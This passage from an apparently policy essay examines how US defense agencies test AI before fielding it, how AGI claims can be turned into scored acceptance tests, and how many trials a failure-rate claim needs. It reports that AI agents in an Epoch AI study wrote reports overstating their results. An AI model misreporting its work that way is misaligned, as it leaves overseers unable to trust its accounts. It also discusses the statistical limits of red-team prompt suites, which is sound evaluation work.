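The manual took effect on 9 December 2024 and appears to still be in force. DOT&E's *DoDI 5000.98 and DoDM Information*, a page on the test director's website, lists it among the five manuals under the parent instruction, with no notice of cancellation. The Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log*, which runs to 8 April 2026, includes no replacement for the parent instruction, although it does not track the manuals individually. An instruction that uses the department's newer name, Department of War, still requires testers to follow the parent instruction and two of the sister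 manuals.

### Purchases that escape

Section 4171 stops a program at the point where a factory would begin full production. Software has no such point, because a program with one working copy can install thousands more in an afternoon. The law gives the test director no equivalent moment at which to delay deployment.

Congress widened this gap by creating faster ways to buy. The software acquisition pathway is meant to deliver a first usable version within about a year and then improve it in short cycles. By law, software bought this way does not count as a major defense acquisition program, the category on which section 4171 depends. Rapid prototyping, another fast route, allows a program up to five years to build a prototype that works in an operational setting, and troops can keep it afterwards. A unit may therefore depend on a system that has never had a full operational test.

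Programs that take these routes still face some testing requirements. The parent instruction and the AI manual both cover every acquisition pathway, and the test director can add a program to the oversight list. But these requirements are departmental rules, which the department can relax, whereas a statute requires testing for major weapons.

Commercial models that the vendor runs as a service are even further from the traditional process. The largest example is GenAI.mil, a platform that has given military and civilian staff access to commercial models since December 2025, starting with Google's Gemini for Government. ChatAI's *The Pentagon Turns to AI to Draft Congressional Reports* quotes figures from Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, who said that the number of users rose from 80,000 in that first month to 1.5 million in June 2026. That is more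 than two-fifths of the department's roughly 3.5 million employees. A general-purpose subscription is not a weapon and has no production run, and the AI manual, which contains the department's most detailed AI test rules, excludes the kind of model that it provides.

#### The software pathway on paper

Lugo and Davis used their imaginary targeting system to find out whether the rules of the software pathway tell a program office what to do about AI. For comparison, they invented a conventional application that plans fuel-efficient flights from weather, airspace and aircraft data. They took both programs through the pathway's planning phase in five episodes, covering data, testing, cybersecurity, upkeep after delivery and human oversight, and asked in each whether the rules gave explicit, partial or no support. Support was explicit if a document contained a direct order, a named role, a trigger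 for a decision or a specific content requirement. It was partial if the guidance was relevant but too vague to follow consistently.

For the AI system, only testing was rated "explicit", and only with supplementary guidance from the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), the Pentagon's central AI office. The other four areas were rated "partial". The pathway's core documents do not explain how to set a pass mark for a system whose answers vary, so a program office that overlooks the supplement may fall back on tests for ordinary software, which always gives the same output for the same input. By contrast, Lugo and Davis judged the existing guidance generally sufficient for the flight planner in the comparisons on data, testing and cybersecurity.

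The cybersecurity gap matters most to a buyer checking a claim. Lugo and Davis found no clear requirement to record which data, model weights, software build and settings went into each release. Without that record, a program may be unable to show that the fielded product is the one that passed the test. If the system later picks a wrong target, investigators may also be unable to tell whether a software fault or poisoned data was the cause.

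These are judgments about documents, and the study does not follow any real purchase. One analyst did all the coding, because only one of the two authors had worked in defense acquisition, so there is no measure of whether a second expert would have agreed. The list of governing documents includes an older instruction on testing, 5000.89, but surprisingly omits Instruction 5000.98, which replaced its parts on operational testing, and Manual 5000.101, the Pentagon's manual on operational testing of AI. The manual covers the software pathway and has rules on tracking model versions and on when to retest, so including it might have improved some of the "partial" ratings. But the omission also gives some support to the study's claim that the guidance is scattered, since a busy program office could easily miss a manual that an acquisition professional did not list when collecting the relevant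 rules.

### Who can require a test or waive one

Only Congress can remove the requirement in section 4171. The test director approves exceptions to the AI manual for systems on the oversight list. For all other systems, the heads of the services and agencies are to follow the manual's procedures, and the manual does not name anyone who can approve an exception.

In January 2026 the Secretary of Defense issued an AI strategy that directs the department to field new frontier models, the most capable on the market, within 30 days of their public release. The strategy lists testing and certification among the obstacles to rapid fielding, and it sets up a board that can waive requirements that are not in statute. Manual 5000.101 and its parent instruction are departmental rules, so the board could presumably waive either of them, at least where no law requires the test, but it could not waive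 section 4171, which is a statute.

According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (14 October 2026), the strategy also made the "objectivity" of a model a primary criterion for buying it and directed the department to judge new AI by its effect on the mission. That effect is close to what an operational test measures, so an office that wants a proper test could cite this direction as a reason to run one.

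Five months later the president signed a broader directive that also covers the intelligence agencies. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) makes assurance one of four pillars of policy. Agencies must test and validate AI, and the systems they adopt must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The memorandum defines reliability as performing as required under given conditions, and robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, including ones the system wasn't intended for. If a vendor reports a low error rate on clean text, that is evidence of reliability but not of robustness.

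Under the same memorandum, which replaced a Biden-era directive, agencies must make the most advanced models broadly available "without delay". Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes this as a decisive shift from governance first to adoption first. That fairly describes the memorandum's emphasis, but the text doesn't exempt anyone from testing. It also creates no right enforceable in court, so outsiders can't use it to insist on testing.

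Much depends on what officials write to carry out the memorandum, which the president signed on 5 June 2026. The Secretary of Defense, acting through the director of the National Security Agency, and the Director of National Intelligence had 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard methods for testing national-security AI. The methods go first to two senior White House officials for review, and some may be classified. An office with the right clearances should therefore ask for them directly, because the agencies may have met the deadline even if the methods are not online. The memorandum also called for a roadmap on computing that should include a test range for national-security AI, if Congress provides the money.

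The president also ordered the department to revise Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, by 3 September 2026. The 2023 version requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, and lets the deputy secretary waive the review in cases of urgent military need. A buyer of such a weapon would need to check whether the revised version keeps both the review and the waiver.

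Congress has set slower deadlines. Section 1533 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 required the department to form a team on assessing AI models by 1 June 2026. The department then has until 1 June 2027 to produce a common assessment framework and until 1 January 2028 to assess its major AI systems. Both the framework and the assessments will come too late for a buyer who has to sign a contract this winter. Sections 6602 and 6603 of the act deal with AI at the intelligence agencies, and section 1535 sets up a committee on more advanced AI, including AGI.

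The next annual act could change any of this. In mid-October 2026, Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (2026) compared the version of the fiscal 2027 act that the full House had passed with the Senate Armed Services Committee's version. Until the two chambers agree on a text and the president signs it, a program office has to plan around the fiscal 2026 provisions.

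| Rule | What it requires | Who can relax it |
|---|---|---|
| Title 10, section 4171 | A completed operational test before full production of a major weapon | Congress |
| Department of Defense Manual 5000.101 | Operational tests of AI on data withheld from the developer, but not for generative AI | The test director, for systems on the oversight list, and presumably the waiver board |
| January 2026 AI strategy | New frontier models in use within 30 days of release | The Secretary of Defense |
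| White House memorandum NSPM-11 | Testing as policy, with standard methods to follow | The president |
| Fiscal 2026 act, section 1533 | A common framework by June 2027 and assessments by January 2028 | Congress |

None of these rules prevents an office from testing more than is required. A waiver removes only the requirement to test, so a program manager who doubts a vendor can still write a test into the contract if there is time and someone to run it.

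Britain places more responsibility on named individuals. JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's November 2024 directive on dependable AI, covers the whole life of an AI system and requires the main defence organizations to appoint a senior officer accountable for responsible AI. Riskier uses need approval from more senior people. These rules make it easier to find out who accepted a risk. But JSP 936 is a ministry rule, like the Pentagon's AI manual, and Britain has no test director with a legal duty to report to the legislature.

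### Fewer people to run the tests

On 27 May 2025 Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth ordered cuts to the test director's office, Everstine reported in *Hegseth Memo Targets Pentagon Test And Evaluation Office*. The order reduced the staff from 94 to 46 (30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader) and ended the office's contractor support. Hegseth argued that the office had taken on redundant work that no law required, and put the savings at more than $300 million a year.

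Some specialists welcomed the change. Jones (2025), in *After DOT&E*, presents it as a way to make testing more agile, reduce bureaucratic friction and return the office to its core legal mission. This may be right for conventional weapons, since the service test agencies run the trials and the director's staff mainly review plans and results. But AI makes the reviewing harder, because someone has to judge whether a hidden dataset really differs from the training data, and few people can do that.

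In December 2025 GAO examined the department's policies on weapons testing and made 13 recommendations. It wanted programs to involve testers in planning a purchase, test repeatedly as a design develops, and seek users' views throughout. The department agreed with seven of the recommendations, partly agreed with five and disagreed with one. The report supports both sides of the argument over speed, because GAO asked for quicker and more continuous testing as well as more testing.

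More worryingly, GAO found in June 2026 that, because of the staff cuts, weapons were reaching troops with "undocumented shortfalls" in effectiveness, suitability and survivability (Scanlon, 2026, *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*). Without a record of these shortfalls, units can't plan around them as they often can with known weaknesses.

That August the Pentagon stopped publishing its weapons-testing reports. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) describes the department's argument that cuts to the testing office save money, and critics' warning that they could lead to costly mistakes. The change does not end the director's statutory duty to report to Congress on major weapons. But officials elsewhere in government now have one fewer place to check how a vendor's last product performed. The command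 that bought Sniffex detectors could have found a public report, though it might not have read it.

The third set of findings, in GAO's October 2026 report, concerns the department's AI office, the CDAO. Part of the job of its Responsible AI Division is to build trust in AI through assessment, testing and monitoring. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the division had filled only three of its ten authorized posts as of February 2026. By then the department had reported 378 uses of AI. The division does not have to test each of them, since the services do most of that work, but the services look to the CDAO for methods and advice. The CDAO's supplementary guidance is also why Lugo and Davis could rate the software pathway's support for testing as "explicit".

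Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) summarizes other findings from the same GAO report. The council where the services share information on responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and officials from four parts of the department said they had problems during that time that collaboration would have eased. The department had not completed 29 of the 64 tasks in its 2022 plan for responsible AI. It accepted GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and to address the staffing problem, although CDAO officials thought they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during the current restructuring.

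Two answers to GAO's survey describe obstacles to testing extraordinary claims. The Marine Corps said the department's responsible-AI tools were not available on classified systems, where a secret product would have to be tested. The Air Force said vendors' proprietary models were not transparent about their data, algorithms or characteristics, much the same information that Manual 5000.101 directs testers to obtain. GAO surveyed only ten organizations, each about a single use of AI, so their answers do not show how common either problem is.

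Officials at the CDAO dispute that reorganization has weakened it. In August 2025 the department had the office report to the under secretary for research and engineering instead of the deputy secretary. Andrew Mapes, the office's acting principal deputy, argued in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the move let the office drop some administrative work and concentrate on delivering AI across the department. He may well be right about delivery, but his argument leaves open who will check what the office delivers.

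### Speed or testing first

The case for speed is stronger than its critics often allow. A new model may replace an old one within months, so a year-long test may end after the tested model has gone out of use. Rivals are also fielding AI, and troops who wait for a finished report may fight without a tool that would have saved some of them. Use also produces evidence, because a million people who try a product every day will find faults that no test team thought of. The benefits can be large if officials' accounts are right. Fortune (2026) reported that Michael told an audience AI could spend five hours drafting a report to Congress that would otherwise take 200 hours of staff time.

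Advocates of testing first can use the same example. Michael described the time saved but did not say how many errors the draft contained. If the tool invents a figure and a tired official misses it, the error reaches the people responsible for overseeing the department. Users notice a crash or an absurd answer, but they seldom notice a plausible falsehood or an important document missing from a summary. The operators of the bomb detectors used them every day, and many remained convinced that they worked. Daily use can also make a bad product harder to remove, because staff forget the old way of working and managers have budgeted for the savings.

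Whether it makes sense to skip an operational test depends largely on whether a user can see an error and undo it. For a first draft of a routine letter, the user can usually do both, and a long test would waste time. For a system that recommends targets, the operator may have seconds to decide and cannot take back a strike. The need to field such a system quickly is a poor reason to skip the test, even if the enemy's system is also untested, because a weapon that picks the wrong targets is no advantage. Many intelligence tools fall between these cases. An analyst could check a summary against its sources, but that would take the time the tool was bought to save.

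The choice is also less stark than the 30-day rule suggests. Designing a good operational test takes months, but an office can do most of the work before the next model exists. It can collect held-out tasks, set the pass mark, write the scripts and recruit a few experienced users. When a vendor releases a new model, the office might run the automated part overnight and spend a week watching people work with it. The AI manual already tells testers to automate as much as they can. Building such a test takes a small permanent staff, and most of the cost comes before the first model arrives. Offices could reduce that cost by learning from one another. In its audit of AI purchases, GAO recommended that the Defense Department and three civilian agencies systematically collect lessons from their AI acquisitions so that other agencies can apply them.

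## Testing a claim of general intelligence

An office that wants a test ready before the product arrives must first decide what to measure. For most software, the vendor's claim is specific enough to determine this, but a claim to have built AGI is not. AGI has no agreed definition, so a product can meet one definition and fail another. Until the vendor restates the claim as results on particular tasks, the buyer has no sound reason to accept or reject it.

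American law does not define artificial general intelligence (AGI). *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025) requires the Department of Defense to set up a committee of senior officials, the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee, by 1 April 2026. The committee's duties include developing a policy for evaluating and adopting AI systems that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence". The section uses that term four times but defines only "artificial intelligence" and "innovation ecosystem". DefenseScoop's article on the bill, *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence*, uses a definition from IBM. The deputy secretary must report to Congress by 31 January 2027 and publish the unclassified part of the report. The committee could define AGI there, though the section does not require it to.

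In March 2026 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said on a podcast, "I think we've achieved AGI." *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the host had asked whether AI could start a technology company and grow it to a value of $1 billion. Huang thought it could, but added that the company need not stay that valuable. Later in the conversation he put the chance that 100,000 AI agents could build Nvidia at zero. The two answers are consistent because they concern different tasks, but a reader could not tell from the headline alone what a product could do.

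Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held only under a definition based on task performance. It failed under definitions based on levels of capability, on psychological tests designed for people, and on how efficiently a system learns new skills. Under an economic definition, the result was unclear without evidence that AI was replacing workers. Aguilera Briones did the scoring alone, so another reader might reach different verdicts. A buyer can still use the exercise to ask a vendor which people the product matches, at which tasks, and under what conditions. Aguilera Briones would also ask who wrote the definition, who profits from it, and who may change it.

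### The OpenAI and Microsoft clause

For almost seven years, the terms of OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft depended on AGI. OpenAI's 2018 charter had defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). When Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, it gained commercial rights to OpenAI's technology only until AGI arrived. Kahn reports that OpenAI's nonprofit board was to decide when AGI had arrived, so OpenAI could cut off Microsoft's rights by declaring that it had.

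Under the companies' 2023 agreement, AGI would reportedly exist once OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Accountants can check a profit, so this was far more definite than the charter. But profit is a poor measure of generality. A company might earn $100 billion from advertising on a fairly limited product, and a general system might earn little if rivals sold similar ones cheaply. The reported wording also referred to the ability to generate profits, so the companies could have disputed whether OpenAI had that ability long before any money arrived.

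In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI (OpenAI, 2025). Microsoft's rights to models and products would now run through 2032 regardless of the panel's decision. However, its share of OpenAI's revenue would last only until the panel verified AGI, and its rights to confidential research methods would end at verification or in 2030, whichever came first. The announcement did not include the names of the panel's members or the definition of AGI they would use.

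The panel arrangement lasted six months. On 27 April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison, a programmer who had traced the clause through the companies' public statements, concluded that it was no longer in effect.

A vendor that gains from declaring success should not be the one to declare it, and a number is useful only if it measures the ability in question. A panel can make the decision instead, but its members still need a test, so the contract should fix their names, the tasks and the pass marks before anyone signs. OpenAI and Microsoft ended up with dates and a cap. A procurement contract can likewise leave out the word AGI and pay for specific results delivered by set dates.

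### Two definitions that can be scored

Some researchers want to drop the term "AGI", as the title of *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) suggests. Others have tried to make it measurable. In 2023, Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed Levels of AGI, which grades a system on performance, meaning how well it does a task compared with people, and generality, meaning the range of tasks on which it reaches a target level of performance.

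*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) summarizes levels of AGI performance. A "Competent" AGI performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks. "Expert" requires the 90th percentile and "Virtuoso" the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. AI from around 2024 reached only "Emerging", the level below Competent. The comparison with skilled adults matters to buyers because a translation tool has to compete with translators, not the general public. To count as general, a system must handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

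The main criticism is that Morris and colleagues treat generality as a choice between "narrow" and "general". *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes how Kasirzadeh and Gabriel replaced this with five degrees of generality, based on how many kinds of task a system masters. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) adds a "broad" category between the two. Most products that a vendor might call AGI would probably fall between narrow and general. Requiring a given level of performance on "most" tasks is also a problem, because a system could meet that requirement and fail at the task the buyer needs.

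Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define it as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They break this into ten domains taken from a long-established theory of human intelligence, and give each 10% of a total score:

- general knowledge
- reading and writing
- mathematics
- reasoning about new problems
- working memory
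- storing long-term memories
- retrieving them accurately
- visual processing
- auditory processing
- speed

A score of 100% would mean AGI. GPT-4, released in 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57%. Newer models would probably do better. The scheme is a list of well-described tasks rather than an automatic test, so evaluators can score a system by hand and update the questions.

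Critics object mostly to how the scores are combined. GPT-5 received full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but nothing for storing long-term memories. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether a system that cannot retain new information from one session to the next is generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) similarly criticizes the use of an ordinary average, which would give 90% to a system with full marks in nine domains and zero in memory. The geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together, would be zero. Such a system's usefulness presumably lies somewhere between these figures and depends on whether the job requires memory. An analyst might manage with an assistant that forgets everything overnight when translating separate documents, but not when following one smuggling network for a year.

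Google DeepMind researchers proposed a stricter standard in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026). They argue that earlier efforts do not cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people. According to Kahn, they suggest that an AGI should at least match the median adult in all ten of their chosen faculties, so a high score in one cannot make up for a low score in another. They also offered $200,000 in prizes to outsiders who help build tests for the five faculties where existing tests are weakest. A vendor that claims to meet this definition today is therefore claiming results in some faculties for which few adequate tests exist.

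### Turning the claim into a test

Neither definition can serve as an acceptance test on its own, because neither covers the buyer's work. Hendrycks and colleagues say their score does not directly predict which jobs AI will automate. But a buyer can divide its mission into separate domains, as Hendrycks does, and compare the product with skilled people in each, as Morris does. The restated claim might be that the product does at least as well as qualified staff, given the same files and time, in every family of tasks the office performs. Testing could show this claim to be false, whereas Olsher's "proof by property" includes no such test.

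A task family is a group of jobs that need similar skills and that graders can mark in the same way. The office can list its families from a year's log of requests, which is more reliable than asking managers what their staff do. Some work will be too hard to test, and the office should write down what it leaves out. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) faced this problem in *Remote Labor Index*, a test built from real freelance projects. They started with the 64 categories of work on Upwork, a freelancing website, and removed those that did not suit a standard test, such as work involving physical labor. That left 43 categories, and the finished test covers 23. They also excluded projects that required dealing with people. An intelligence office that did the same would leave out the conversation in which an analyst finds out what a commander wants to know.

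A vendor that picks the tasks will choose those its product does well, and a skeptical buyer may choose those it does badly. Drawing tasks at random from the log avoids both problems. The requests must be recent enough and secret enough to count as held-out tasks. Using finished requests also saves money, because the office has already paid a person to do the work. Mazeika and colleagues paid freelancers an average of $41 for samples of existing work, whereas the projects in their test had cost an average of $633 to produce.

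A vendor that knows every family in advance can train its product for each one. The product may be good, but the test will not have shown that it can handle anything else, which is what "general" means. The office should therefore withhold some families until after delivery. When it signs the contract, it can seal a list of, say, ten more families and later draw two by lot in front of the vendor. Sealing the list prevents the office from choosing families to target weak points it has found in the product. Each family should be work that a trained staff member could reasonably take on, and the product should get the same written introduction as a person.

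The help a product receives during a test can change the result, so the contract should specify what is allowed. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested five AI agents on 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, once with web search and once without. The agents could write and run programs in both runs. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 problems with the web and 46 without it. GLM 5.3, a Chinese model, solved 21 with the web and 26 without it, largely because an early sign error in the web run spread through a set of linked problems. An office whose network has no internet connection should test the product without one, and should avoid linked tasks in which one error can cause several failures. The contract should also limit the time and computing power for each task, and forbid the vendor's engineers from rephrasing questions once the test has begun.

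The product's score means little unless it is compared with two others. The first is the score of the office's own staff on the same tasks with the same files. People disagree and make mistakes, so a pass mark of 100% would reject a product that was better than every member of staff. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) provide a model for this comparison in *We tried to automate Epoch*. They tested AI on the regular work of their employer, the research group Epoch AI, including graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standards they expect of human work. The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

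The other score comes from a simpler system, such as a commercial model the office already has, connected to an ordinary search tool. If the simpler system scores equally well, the new product may still be good, but the office has no reason to pay an extraordinary price for it. Testing the simpler system costs little because the tasks and graders are already in place.

Finally, the office should set a pass mark for each family and require the product to reach all of them. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) proposes such a scheme, which tests an agent on several sets of tasks in each family, counts only the worst result, and sets a separate threshold for each family. Counting only the worst result is strict, and a buyer might reserve it for work where failure is dangerous.

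### An intelligence-analysis assistant

Suppose a vendor tells an intelligence office that its assistant is an AGI that can do anything an analyst can. The contract names four task families and leaves two to be drawn after delivery. For each task, the office collects one answer from an analyst who has not seen the request, one from the assistant and one from the rival model. Experienced analysts from another office then grade the answers, presented in random order, in the same format and without names.

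The graders decide whether the requester should have accepted the answer. Mazeika and colleagues chose a similar overall judgment after finding that work could satisfy a detailed checklist and still fall below professional standards. Their graders agreed with one another more than 94% of the time. In this example, the graders must also reject any answer that cites a nonexistent report.

The pass mark in each family is the analysts' score minus five percentage points. Without that allowance, a product exactly as good as the analysts would fail about half the time by chance. The table shows invented results, given as the percentage of answers that the graders accepted.

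| Task family | Analysts | Assistant | Rival | Pass mark | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarize foreign-language reports | 90% | 99% | 97% | 85% | Pass |
| Find facts in the files and cite them | 85% | 98% | 94% | 80% | Pass |
| Reconcile conflicting reports | 80% | 94% | 82% | 75% | Pass |
| Write an assessment that weighs alternatives | 75% | 86% | 71% | 70% | Pass |
| Apply corrections given earlier in the week (drawn after delivery) | 85% | 55% | 52% | 80% | Fail |
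| Decide what to investigate next (drawn after delivery) | 70% | 62% | 54% | 65% | Fail |
| Average | 81% | 82% | 75% | | |

On average the assistant beats the analysts, and a vendor could truthfully advertise that. But it forgets or misapplies corrections so often that it misses the pass mark by 25 points, so the claim of general intelligence fails.

The office need not reject the assistant, which did better than the analysts in the four task families named in the contract. It scored only two points higher than the rival on summaries and four on finding facts, but 12 higher on reconciling reports and 15 on assessments. The office might use the cheap rival for summaries and searches, and buy the assistant at an ordinary price for the harder analysis. If the contract had allowed only a yes or no on AGI, the office would have lost a useful tool.

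The assistant missed the pass mark for deciding what to investigate by only three points, which could be bad luck. Requiring a pass in every family makes a true claim more likely to fail by bad luck. Suppose a product that matches the analysts has a 95% chance of passing in any one family. If the results are independent, its chance of passing all six is 0.95⁶, or about 74%, so the office would reject a true claim roughly one time in four.

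One retest with fresh tasks in each failed family would raise the chance of passing all six families to about 98%. It would also help bad products: one with a real gap in one family, and a 10% chance of passing that family anyway, would have a 19% chance with two attempts. The office can reduce the risk of both failing good products and passing bad ones by setting more tasks in each family. It should also fix the number of retests in the contract so that a vendor cannot keep asking for another.

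### What current tests show about breadth

The Remote Labor Index is one of the broadest tests of whether AI can do paid work. It has 240 projects in fields such as architecture, product design, video production and data analysis, and 230 of them are private. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours. An AI agent gets the client's instructions and files. Graders then decide whether its work is at least as good as the professional's and whether a reasonable client would accept it.

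In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026 Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, against about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The best public model therefore still fails on more than half of the projects, which is hard to reconcile with a claim to match people at everything. The comparison is somewhat unfair to AI, however, because it includes only projects that a professional completed successfully, and a second professional with the same instructions would sometimes fail too.

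The best score rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months. An office that rejected a claim of broad ability in 2025 should therefore keep its tasks secret and rerun them before rejecting a similar claim now.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures how long a task AI can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that its researchers first estimate how long each task takes a human expert, and then fit a curve that relates that time to the AI's chance of success. The time horizon is the task length at which the chance is 50%. One simple form of the curve is

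p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The horizon had been about an hour in March 2025, and it was doubling about every 3.6 months. A model fails half the time on tasks as long as its horizon, so a 27-hour horizon doesn't mean it can reliably do three days of an analyst's work unaided, though a vendor could easily make it sound that way. If b is 1, the chance of success reaches 80% only for tasks of less than seven hours, and 95% only for tasks of about an hour and a half. A buyer should ask for the horizon at the reliability the mission needs.

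Other researchers have found the trend more reliable than the individual figures. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, putting a 27-hour horizon anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, studied 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people two minutes were almost as hard for AI as those taking 30. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily, so going from 30 minutes to five hours is a much bigger achievement than going from three minutes to 30, although both are tenfold increases.

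Kinniment and colleagues also warn that abilities are getting harder to measure, partly because of the cost. To time two specialists on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours, an evaluator would have to pay for 3,200 hours of work. In a January update, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. An agency with good records of finished work already has some information about how long its tasks take people.

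Many important tasks also have no answer that a computer can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's November update included some of these. When the testers asked models to design new evaluations of AI, METR's staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI found a similar pattern when it studied whether progress has sped up. The acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and so train models more easily. A test made up of easily marked questions will therefore tend to overstate how general a product is. Including tasks like deciding what to investigate next, as in the invented example, corrects for this.

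Epoch AI's October 2026 study of inventing training methods tested originality more directly. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how AI agents tried to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the agents had never seen. The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents ran experiments with thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. The best, GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The agents' written reports overstated these results, so a buyer should have someone check what a product has done rather than rely on the reports it produces.

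The study covers only one invention, which is too few to show that AI cannot do such research. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the human method, so their results are weak evidence of originality. New models can know the solutions to held-out tasks within months, so an office that plans to repeat its test should keep adding new tasks.

Weaknesses can also disappear quickly. Epoch AI tests whether models improve with practice by having them play Earthborne Rangers, a strategy board game that takes a person two to four hours. Early models scored well below an expert, and their scores stayed roughly flat with practice. Since the release of GPT-6 Astra, the best models have scored above the median human on average. They may play better from the start rather than learn more from practice, so a buyer who cares about learning should compare a product's first attempts with its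 later ones.

*TheoPhysEval* shows that the test itself can be wrong. Chandra and colleagues at first marked several of GPT-6 Astra's answers as errors. When they checked with the physicists who had set the problems, they found that the official solutions contained subtle mistakes and the model's answers were right. They also found that two problems did not fully specify which conventions to use, and changed the marking to allow for the agents' choices. Weak answer keys seem to be common. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Epoch AI reviewed eight published benchmarks, verified one, found three flawed, and had too little information to judge the other four.

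Errors in the answer key matter more as products improve. Suppose the key is wrong on 4 tasks in 100. If a weak product gets 40 wrong, nearly all of its apparent failures are real. If a strong product gets only 2 wrong, about two-thirds of its apparent failures come from errors in the key, and the office may reject a true claim because of its own mistakes. The contract should let the vendor challenge any failed answer, and an expert who doesn't know where the answer came from should decide the challenge. If the expert corrects the key, the office should also re-mark the analysts' and the rival's answers. The expert should also recheck a random sample of the answers that passed, because reviewing only failures can only raise the product's score.

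## How many trials a claim needs

A product can pass a short test by luck, even if the answer key is perfect. The number of trials needed to rule out luck depends mainly on the claimed failure rate, and a buyer can calculate it before the test begins.

### The zero-failure rule

Suppose a product fails on a share p of tasks, and the tasks are independent of one another. It gets through one task with probability 1 − p, so it gets through n tasks without a failure with probability (1 − p)^n. The buyer wants such a clean run to be unlikely for any product that fails at rate p or worse. At a confidence level C, that means

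(1 − p)^n ≤ 1 − C

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives the smallest number of trials:

n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

At 95% confidence, a buyer needs 299 trials without a failure to show that the failure rate is below 1%, 998 for the 0.3% that Primer advertised, and 2,995 for 0.1%. Dividing three by the rate gives roughly the same numbers. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, because some surgeons were claiming that no patient had died in their series of operations. By the same rule, the highest plausible failure rate after n trials without a failure is about 3/n.

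*Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), which studies laser sensors that detect objects, stresses that these numbers are minimums. One failure raises the number of trials needed for a 1% claim from 299 to 473.

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) applied the rule to eight public test suites, most of them collections of prompts meant to draw harmful answers from a model. Seven were large enough to support a claim that a model's failure rate is below 1%. None could support a claim of 0.1%, since the largest had only 2,100 items. AdvBench, a popular suite, has 520 prompts, and a model that gives a harmful answer once in a thousand times would have a 59% chance of passing all of them.

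A reported failure rate of 0% means little without the number of trials, as *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out in an audit of AI developers' published results. There may even have been some failures, if the developer rounded the figure down.

### Two risks in an acceptance plan

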